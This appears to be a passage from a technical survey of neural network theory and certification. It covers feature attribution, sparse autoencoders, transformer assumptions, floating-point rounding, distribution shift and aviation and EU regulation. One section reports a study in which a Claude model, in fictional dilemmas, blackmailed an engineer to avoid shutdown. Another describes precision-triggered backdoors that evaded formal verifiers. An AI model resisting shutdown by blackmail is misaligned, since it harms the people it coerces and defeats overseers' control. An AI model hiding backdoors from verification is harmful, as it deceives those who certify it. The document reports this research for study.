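The theorem assumes that the model could combine the behaviour in question near the input with almost any behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks are flexible enough for this, but training might rule out the combinations that cause the problem. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images. Both methods predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output about as accurately as random guessing. Simple gradients sometimes did better on tables, but not on images. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For the two models above, running each at 0.95 and 1.05 is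 enough.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two equally good models rely on two such features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so it isn't stable. Leaving the two features unranked avoids this but makes the ranking incomplete. Lean has checked the four-line proof. The result applies when one ranking has to cover several models, so it does not rule out a correct ranking for a single trained model.

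### When does a sparse autoencoder find the true features?

Sparse autoencoders assume that a model's activations are sums of a few features, each with its own direction. Whether they can recover the true features depends on how much the directions overlap and on which features occur together.

Suppose the directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ have length 1 and the inner product of any two lies between −μ and μ. An activation *x* is the sum of *k* of them, each with strength 1. If the autoencoder already has the right directions, it can compute $d_j\cdot x$ for each feature. The result is at least 1 − (*k*−1)μ for an active feature and at most *k*μ for an inactive one. A threshold can therefore separate them perfectly if

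$$(2k-1)\,\mu<1$$

With μ = 0.05, this works for up to 10 active features. The dictionary for GPT-2 small described earlier has 24,576 features in 768 dimensions. Welch's inequality implies that μ must be at least 0.035 for that many directions, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features even with the best possible arrangement. The autoencoder may succeed with more, because the calculation assumes that all the overlaps add up in the worst way.

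Finding the right directions is harder. Mathematicians have proved that only one dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries, can explain the data with so few active features if the directions are sufficiently independent and the data contain enough varied examples of different feature combinations. But text may not contain those combinations. For example, a feature for dogs may never occur without a feature for animals.

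Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ at right angles, and a dog activates both. An autoencoder could replace $d_2$ with $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$ and still reconstruct every activation perfectly. It would then need one active feature for a dog instead of two, with a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours the wrong dictionary, in which the "animal" feature is inactive for dogs. A recovery theorem has to exclude such cases by an assumption that is hard to check without already knowing the true features.

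### Two circuits in one small network

Uniqueness can fail even in a network small enough to test completely. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The operation ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same:

- $v_1=x_2$
- $v_2=v_3=x_1$
- $v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2$
- $v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0$

The network's output is $v_1\oplus v_2\oplus\dots\oplus v_6$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, and so do $v_4$ and $v_5$, which leaves $x_2$. Testing a circuit means setting every component outside it to 0.

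| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Network | Circuit $\{v_1\}$ | Circuit $\{v_2,v_4\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 |

Both circuits match the network on every input, and each needs all of its components to do so. But they share no components and suggest different explanations: in one, the network copies $x_2$, while in the other, it mixes $x_1$ into $x_2$ and then removes $x_1$. Choosing the smaller circuit favours the copying explanation, but in the full network, setting any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ to 0 changes the output on some input.

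The one-at-a-time search finds neither circuit. It can delete only $v_6$ and then stops at $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$, because removing any single component from that set makes the circuit fail. The test is not monotonic, since $\{v_1\}$ passes but $\{v_1,v_2\}$ fails.

Patching with values from another input does not distinguish the two circuits either. Both still pass, because the patched components cancel one another whichever input the values come from. They fail only if different components may take their values from different inputs. A circuit then passes only if it contains all of $v_1$ to $v_5$, so the only minimal circuit is the one that leaves out just the component that always outputs 0.

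## How do the transformers in the theorems differ from deployed ones?

Most theorems in the earlier sections concern models simpler than a deployed language model. The table lists what each family of results assumes. Its last row describes a typical large open-weight model, because the developers of the leading closed models publish few details of their designs.

| Results | Architecture | Data | Learner | Arithmetic |
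|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bounds, Edelman and colleagues | softmax attention, weights of limited size | independent sequences from one distribution | any | real numbers |
| Compression bounds, Finzi and colleagues | the trained model, rounded and smoothed | contexts as given, next tokens redrawn | any | that of the program tested |
| Max-margin theorems | one attention layer | one informative token per sequence | gradient descent in very small steps | real numbers |
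| Length generalisation, Huang and colleagues | causal softmax attention, no normalisation, no positions or learned ones | every string up to half the maximum length | idealised minimiser of a penalty | unlimited precision, except in attention scores |
| Certifying sets, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis | averaging-hard attention to all positions | all bit strings of one length | any setting of the weights | finite precision |
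| Region certificates, Liu and colleagues | small classifiers with simplified normalisation | slight changes to one word's vector | none (finished model) | real numbers |
| Compact proofs, Gross and colleagues | one attention layer, no feedforward part or normalisation | all 16.8 million inputs | none (finished model) | real numbers |
| Deployed language model | dozens of causal softmax layers, normalisation, rotary positions, often mixture-of-experts | web text, then training tasks, then users' requests | gradient descent, then reinforcement learning | 16-bit or 8-bit floating point |

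Some of these differences are harmless. A compression bound, for instance, holds for any architecture and any training method. Others could change a conclusion.

### Attention and normalisation

Deployed models use softmax attention. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that theorists turned to hard attention because the exponentials in softmax are difficult to analyse. If every head must attend to exactly one position, a Boolean circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, can simulate the transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) recounts that such a transformer therefore can't compute parity. Such a transformer also can't decide whether a string has more a's than b's, but a softmax head can do so by spreading its attention evenly, so this second limit doesn't carry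 over to deployed models. Averaging-hard attention can count too, and Svete and colleagues proved that softmax can reproduce it, which makes it a safer simplification.

Huang and colleagues keep softmax but multiply every attention score by the logarithm of the input's length, which the standard formula does not do. Suppose one token's score is 2 higher than every other token's. With the extra factor, that token gets 99.9% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, and an even larger share among a million. Without the factor, it gets only 0.7% among 1,000 tokens, and even a lead of 10 would give it only 2% among a million. The guarantee may therefore fail for standard models on very long inputs when the task depends on finding one token. The GPT-2 model that Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned did not show this problem, but their inputs were at most 200 tokens long.

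Layer normalisation, which can magnify small differences as Hahn and Rofin describe, uses this formula, where μ is the mean of a vector's entries and σ is their spread:

$$\nu(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Normalisation includes a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the vector (0.001, −0.001) becomes (0.30, −0.30). According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), normalisation can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how one models the normalisation. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that normalisation also affects the model's Lipschitz continuity.

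Normalisation can severely weaken certificates because the slope of its formula can reach 1/√ε, or 316 when ε = 10⁻⁵. Over 24 normalisation steps, the product of the slopes could be around 10⁶⁰. The transformer certificates of Liu and colleagues and of VNN-COMP hold only for models with simplified normalisation.

Normalisation matters less for results about what transformers can compute. Svete and colleagues explain that threshold circuits can perform normalisation, so upper limits based on these circuits still hold. They also explain that their hand-built transformers need only minimal changes to include it. Huang and colleagues state that their length-generalisation results can accommodate it too.

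### Rotary positions

Many open models encode positions by rotating queries and keys. For one pair of coordinates, the query at position *t* turns through an angle θ*t* and the key at position *s* through θ*s*. Their contribution to the attention score becomes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\theta(t-s)+\varphi\big)$$

where φ is the angle between them before the rotation. Position therefore enters only through the distance *t* − *s*. The C-RASP guarantees don't cover this scheme.

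*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves a limit for heads whose attention score depends only on distance and is highest at a single distance. Such a head looks back the same number of places on every input long enough to allow it. Writing a string in reverse requires looking back 1 place, then 3, then 5 and so on, so no such head can do it at every length. If the training lengths have no upper limit, the head can't even fit the training data perfectly.

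This result agrees with the C-RASP view that copying and reversal are hard, but it concerns a single head that ignores content, and it doesn't guarantee that rotary transformers succeed on the tasks C-RASP can do. In tests by Veitsman and colleagues, C-RASP's predictions held only partly for Llama and Qwen, which have rotary positions, whereas GPT-2 has learned ones. The rotary positions may be the cause, but it may instead be that the researchers only prompted Llama and Qwen.

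### Mixture-of-experts routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. When two experts tie for the last of these places, an arbitrarily small change to the input can swap one for the other and make the output jump. The layer then has no Lipschitz constant, so slope-based certificates and norm-based bounds do not apply directly.

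*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the routing pattern, which leaves a smooth network, and then taking a union bound over patterns. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 128, but only the natural logarithm of that number, about 28, enters the bound for each such choice.

*Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) proves that, in the worst case for regression with squared loss, the amount of data a model needs grows with its total number of experts, however few each token uses. This is plausible, because with 8 of 128 experts active, each expert receives on average only a sixteenth of the tokens. The scaling laws in the earlier paper depend on the active weights, but they assume data with low-dimensional structure, so the two results need not conflict.

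### Real numbers and running programs

Proofs over real numbers ignore the rounding that computers do after almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example. In single precision, which keeps 24 significant bits, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, whereas double precision gives 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. A neuron's output can therefore depend on the precision or order of the calculation, so it can switch on a backdoor when either changes.

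Szász and colleagues built such neurons into a classifier of handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. The researchers then tried eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed a precision backdoor, although the verifiers are sound for the real-number network. All ten also missed one of the backdoors based on order, but that backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments tested.

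These networks are deliberately malicious. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also looked for false certificates in three ordinary image classifiers. The certifier was formally verified, but for networks that run in real arithmetic. Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search found none at the radii normally used for these models, 0.14 to 0.3. The problem grows as the number format gets coarser, and in 16-bit arithmetic false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009.

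Murray then added a million to every neuron's value in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But single-precision numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so large rounding errors remain after the subtraction. The altered model kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found another image within the certified radius that the running program classified differently.

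Murray solves this by bounding the rounding error over the whole region and requiring a margin that exceeds it. The check takes milliseconds per image and has little adverse effect on most of the models. It covers only networks of dense layers with activations, such as ReLU, that add no rounding error of their own, so it does not yet cover attention.

Rounding also changes what a transformer can compute. With exact real-number arithmetic, a transformer without positional encodings or a causal mask can't use the order of its input. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that a floating-point transformer can, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition. It also proves that on long inputs, a floating-point transformer can't represent some functions that a real-number one can, because repeatedly adding the same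 number can stop changing the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 1 repeatedly stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. A C-RASP program counts without limit, so a transformer that added in bfloat16 could not match its counts on long inputs. In single precision, which hardware often uses for such sums, the count stops at about 16.8 million.

A held-out test avoids these problems because it measures the deployed program. If the operator later changes the number format, the result no longer strictly applies.

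### What training finds

Several theorems replace gradient descent with something easier to analyse. The length-generalisation theorem uses an ideal learner that minimises a penalty, and Lintilhac and Shaikh assume that training finds weights no larger or sharper than those of a hand-built network. Huang and colleagues argue that the term of their penalty on attention that depends only on position reflects a real tendency. Standard random initialisation tends to keep that term bounded in a wide network, so training starts from a state the penalty favours.

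Experiments support the ideal learner's predictions for small models. Yang, Veseli and colleagues repeated their test on regular languages with training strings of up to 200 letters and test strings of up to 500. Languages with a C-RASP program again did better than the rest. The difference remains when the results include several random starting points for each language, not just the best starting point.

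Those models learned one task from scratch. A deployed model first learns to predict text and then often goes through reinforcement learning. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes the consequence in terms of states, where a state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Training that changes the model's choices also changes which states it reaches, so a bound on its loss over pretraining text doesn't limit its errors in the states it now reaches. The reinforcement-learning bound of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring complete answers from the updated model, but it applies only to problems from the training distribution.

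### When the inputs come from a new distribution

Suppose the addition checker's training data contain no six-digit sums, but its users submit only six-digit sums. The same training data could come from a world where the labels on six-digit lines follow ordinary arithmetic or from one where those labels are all reversed. The learner returns the same checker in both worlds, and its two error rates add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. No theorem can guarantee an error rate below one half without an assumption that distinguishes the two worlds. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) calls learning hopeless when the training and test distributions are unrelated.

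Covariate shift is the popular assumption that the distribution of inputs may change but the correct answer to each input doesn't. Assuming it doesn't help here, because it already holds in every world, each of which has its own fixed rule for all lengths. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove that covariate shift is not enough if the two input distributions aren't similar, or if no function in the hypothesis class does well on both. This holds for every algorithm that sees no labelled examples from the new distribution. They also show that a common remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another that looks identical in the available data.

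A weaker guarantee still holds if the shift has a known limit. If correct answers stay the same and no input becomes more than *r* times as likely as before, the error rate grows at most *r*-fold. With *r* = 5, the checker's guarantee of 4.2% would become 21%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes theorems that rely on such a limit. No *r* is large enough for the six-digit sums, because their probability in training was zero.

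Another option is to test for the shift. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the learner also receives unlabelled inputs from the new distribution and may refuse to return a classifier. If it does return one, the classifier's error on the new distribution is provably close to a level set by how well a single function can do on both distributions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to neural networks without assuming anything about the new distribution, but its theorems don't cover large transformers.

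Labelled examples from the new distribution restore the ordinary guarantee, because they serve as a new held-out test. With 600 labelled six-digit lines, Hoeffding's inequality gives the finished checker a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. But a small labelled sample may not help much with training. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies a learner that trains on several source distributions to prepare for a target distribution chosen by an adversary. In general, labelled target examples do not reduce the amount of source data the learner needs until there are enough of them to learn the target directly. That number grows like 1/ε² for an accuracy of ε.

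Anthropic met a practical version of this problem with its Claude language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. But they found that training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

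In a different dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Models trained on it matched the best test result with about a 28th of the training text, and did better on the audits. Testing the first models on more held-out dilemmas of the original kind would have given a tight and valid bound for such dilemmas, but not for the audits. The advice results show that good behaviour can carry over to very different situations. The impossibility theorems allow this because they only rule out guaranteeing it.

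### Acting over many steps

A model that uses tools changes its own later inputs. If it deletes the wrong file at step 3, every later step starts from the damaged folder. Suppose a model imitates an expert and disagrees with the expert's action in 0.1% of the situations the expert encounters. Over 100 steps, the chance that it ever leaves the expert's path is at most 10%. After that, it is in situations the 0.1% figure doesn't cover, and the bound doesn't limit what it does.

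*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) shows that skill at single steps is hard to transfer to long tasks for this reason. Transfer from long tasks to single steps is easier. If a mistake at the first step always ruins the task, a model that fails 2% of long tasks makes a mistake on at most 2% of their first steps.

Testing complete runs is therefore better. Each run counts as one example, no matter how strongly its steps depend on one another, and the held-out bound applies as long as future runs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. For a language-model agent, that distribution would have to include its users, the web pages it reads and the software it operates, and nobody knows how to specify it.

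*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the distribution is known. Its transformer controls simulated systems such as pendulums, motors and robot arms, whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control. The goal is to minimise a weighted total of squared deviations and squared effort. Control theory gives the best controller for these systems exactly, and the transformer learned to imitate it. Its input is only recent states and those weights, not the equations of the system. For systems outside the training set, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies.

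If $e_t$ is the difference between the transformer's control and the optimal one at step *t*, the cost of the first τ steps is

$$J_\tau = J^*(x_0)-J^*(x_\tau)+\sum_{t<\tau}e_t^{\top}We_t$$

where $J^*(x)$ is the lowest possible cost of continuing from state *x* for ever, and *W* is a known matrix. The cost of a run therefore exceeds the optimum by at most the final sum, which the researchers can compute.

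For each of 28 systems, the threshold was the largest percentage by which the cost exceeded the optimum in 200 random runs. Another 1,000 runs were then checked against that threshold. Each run lasted 500 steps, with randomly drawn starting state, cost weights and physical parameters, the last of which varied by up to 10%. For the simple pendulum, the threshold was 2%, and two of the 1,000 new runs exceeded it. With 95% confidence, at least 99.4% of new runs from this distribution therefore cost at most 2% more than the optimum.

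Twenty of the 28 systems have thresholds below 10%. For every system, at most 3.1% of new runs exceed the threshold, at 95% confidence. The worst threshold is 1,100%, for an inverted pendulum.

This certificate uses no information about the transformer's architecture. Bin Mohaya and colleagues also prove a covering-number generalisation bound for the transformer's training loss. That bound concerns runs that the optimal controller generates, and it doesn't imply that the transformer keeps a system stable. The certificate from complete runs assumes linear systems without noise and with fully visible states. It doesn't cover machines with parameters outside the tested range, or what the controller does after step 500.

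## What do certification rules and safety proposals ask of such proofs?

The earlier sections used "certificate" to mean evidence about one model that anyone can check. Institutional certification is an authority's decision that a system meets a stated requirement, based on evidence the developer supplies. That evidence may include a theorem, as well as test results, design records and limits on the system's use.

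### Generalisation bounds in aviation

For conventional aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for a neural network because the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which no requirement specifies.

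The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, therefore wants other evidence, some of it from learning theory. One objective in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) is that the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". One example it gives limits the generalisation gap, with probability above 1−δ, using the VC dimension *d* of the model family and the number *n* of training examples:

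$$\text{gap}<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

If *d* is one million, which is modest for a modern network, reducing the right side to one percentage point takes about 124 billion examples.

EASA knew of this problem. In 2020, it and the company Daedalean published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a study of whether developers could guarantee the performance of networks in safety-critical systems. Based on that study, the concept paper states that the bounds for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA leaves room for sharper bounds in future and mentions compression as one way to get them.

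Until then, EASA points applicants to bounds from a separate test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity. For a finished model and a margin of one percentage point, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 test examples at 95% confidence. An applicant can therefore meet the objective without any theory of why the network generalises. EASA notes as a drawback that applicants need a large test set on top of the training data. It also warns that changing the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set.

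Neither kind of bound applies to operation unless the data resemble what the aircraft will encounter. Applicants must therefore define an operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is meant for, such as ranges of altitude and weather. One suggested check divides each range into intervals and counts the data points in every box this creates. With ten parameters and ten intervals for each, there are 10 billion boxes, so most would be empty. For the final tests of the model, EASA suggests covering every combination of intervals for each pair of parameters, which is 4,500 combinations in the same example.

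EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP), a two-year research project, looked for practical ways to meet these objectives. According to the concept paper, the project showed that developers have to judge a dataset's completeness case by case, usually with extensive expert work. The bound's main assumption therefore rests on expert judgement, even if the bound itself is a theorem.

EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness in adverse conditions, but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, which matches the small regions that network verifiers can handle. EASA also expects formal methods to be needed to show that a network keeps its properties when developers convert it to run on aircraft hardware. This is worth proving because Murray's experiments showed that rounding can make a certificate false.

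*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. This argument is sound for the stability and robustness objectives, which cover the whole operational design domain, but doesn't apply to the generalisation objective, which concerns average error. The paper's example of a proof comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers used the Reluplex solver to check ten properties of its early networks, which have only five inputs each.

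The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still to come. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would adapt the specifications to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. An industry standard, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026.

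*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) suggests that other authorities ask developers how they verified a model's generalisation and robustness. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and doesn't prescribe a method of proof.

### Testing for a failure rate of one in a million

Safety requirements can be far stricter than a margin of one percentage point. Suppose a system may fail on at most one input in a million, and a tester draws *n* independent inputs from the distribution the system will meet in use. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when *p* is one in a million:

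$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\approx 2{,}995{,}731$$

So the system must pass about 3 million tests without failure. Using Hoeffding's inequality would raise the number to 1.5 trillion, because the inequality does not account for how little results vary when failures are rare.

A system that meets the requirement may still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it passes all 3 million tests only 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the limit, 74% of the time. The median faulty 12-bit addition checker of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis makes about 0.3 errors per million examples, which meets the requirement, but it would fail this test more often than not. A tester who allows one failure needs about 4.7 million tests. If the developers repair the system after a failure, they have a new system and start the count again with fresh inputs.

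EASA's certification guidance for large aeroplanes limits the probability of catastrophic failure conditions to less than one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Engineers can reduce the number of tests by combining components. If a network and a separate monitor fail independently, each at most once in a thousand uses, they fail together at most once in a million. About 3,700 failure-free tests of each are enough for 95% confidence in both individual rates. But the failures may not be independent, since fog might make both components fail at once. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate without assuming independence means testing them together, which takes 3 million tests again.

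A proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If someone proves that a model is correct on a region that accounts for 99.9% of use, failures can occur only in the remaining 0.1%. A failure rate of one in a thousand there is then low enough, and showing this takes about 3,000 failure-free tests on inputs from outside the region. However, this requires a proof that the model's answers are correct, and most region certificates establish only that the answer stays the same within the region.

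### The ISO/IEC standard on robustness

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international standard on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. The second part, from 2023, sets out how to choose and apply formal methods. It deals with four kinds of property:

- stability, meaning that the output stays the same over a range of inputs;
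- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the inputs vary;
- relevance, or how much each input influences the output;
- reachability, or which states a system under the network's control can get into over several steps.

Local robustness, which most verifiers try to prove, is a stability property. The standard provides a methodology, but developers choose the input range and the tolerance. A claim to have followed the standard means little unless the developer states which property the proof covers and for which inputs.

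### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts job applications and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Developers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. They also need protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

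The article sets no numerical threshold and requires no proof. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand to suit the system's purpose. A held-out test with a confidence level fits that description well. A robustness certificate could be useful supporting evidence, but a developer can comply without one. Harmonised European standards will largely determine what counts as "appropriate", because under the Act, systems that follow them are presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

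These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety legislation covers.

Aviation follows a separate route. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation regulation, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

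### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose much more demanding evidence in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a bound on probability, for example

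$$P_M(\text{the specification is violated})\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every world model }M\text{ under consideration}$$

Suppose an AI system sets insulin doses. The world model describes how a dose changes a patient's blood glucose level, and the specification is that the level never falls below 4. If the level is now 8, and each unit of insulin lowers it by between 1 and 3, the verifier can approve any dose up to 1.33 units.

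Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof holds for the model of the world, and Dickson argues that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model and that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. In the insulin example, the patient may have been drinking alcohol, which the equations leave out.

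Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but they argue that the model can be incomplete. It can leave quantities uncertain, with the bound holding across the whole range of possibilities. A monitor can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens in use, and switch to a safe fallback when they don't match.

This answer is reasonable, but the added caution can rule out useful actions. If the insulin model allows for unusual patients whose glucose falls by up to 8 per unit of insulin, the largest dose the verifier can approve drops from 1.33 to 0.5 units, which may be too little to treat most people. If the model allows for a wide enough range of responses, the only provably safe action is to do nothing. The monitor helps only if it detects the problem before the harm is done, which is more plausible for a slow change in glucose than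 for instructions that someone has already read.

Specifying harm is difficult even with a perfect world model. A limit on blood glucose fits on one line, but the same explanation of a poison may help a doctor or a murderer, so a specification for a chat assistant would have to define which of its effects on readers are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that nobody has to formalise all human values. A specification for a narrow task can rule out a broad class of outcomes that includes the harmful ones, even if it also excludes some harmless ones. This works best for systems that act through a narrow channel, such as a dose or a valve setting, and nobody has a comparable specification for a general assistant.

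### What AI-written proofs change

The verifier once looked like an equally serious obstacle, because experts took so long to write formal proofs about complicated systems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean checks those lines, so to trust the result a person needs to read only the theorem's statement, which takes a line or two, and the definitions it uses.

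Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, although no one has proved it. A theorem about a language model would have to specify billions of weights, the hardware's rounding rules, the set of inputs and what counts as a correct answer. The weights and rounding rules make the statement long, but they are well defined. A correct answer is easy to define for addition, but no definition is available for most of what people ask language models to do.

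Even for addition, it's possible to choose the wrong statement to prove. A checker that answers "wrong" every time satisfies "whenever the checker answers 'right', the sum is correct", even though that sounds like a safety guarantee. Lean would accept a proof of this, and a more powerful prover would find the proof sooner without fixing the statement.

Trained models often make rare mistakes, so the claim that a model is right on every input may be false, and no prover can establish a false claim. A weaker claim, such as 99% accuracy over all inputs, may be true but have no short proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that the small errors in a network's weights often cancel without any short explanation of why, in which case a proof may need nearly as much computation as running the model on every input.

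AI provers look more useful when the theorem is about something other than the network. A language model could write an ordinary program that checks additions, together with a Lean proof that the program is correct for numbers of any length. The language model's reliability wouldn't matter, because the proof concerns only the program. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows for this, since a verifier can check an AI system's plan or program without analysing the system itself. Someone still has to specify what the program should do, and nobody knows how to do that for many tasks, such as recognising a runway in a photograph. In such cases a prover can still prove properties of the conventional software around a network, such as the code that moves Mohsenvand's Sketchpad from cell to cell.
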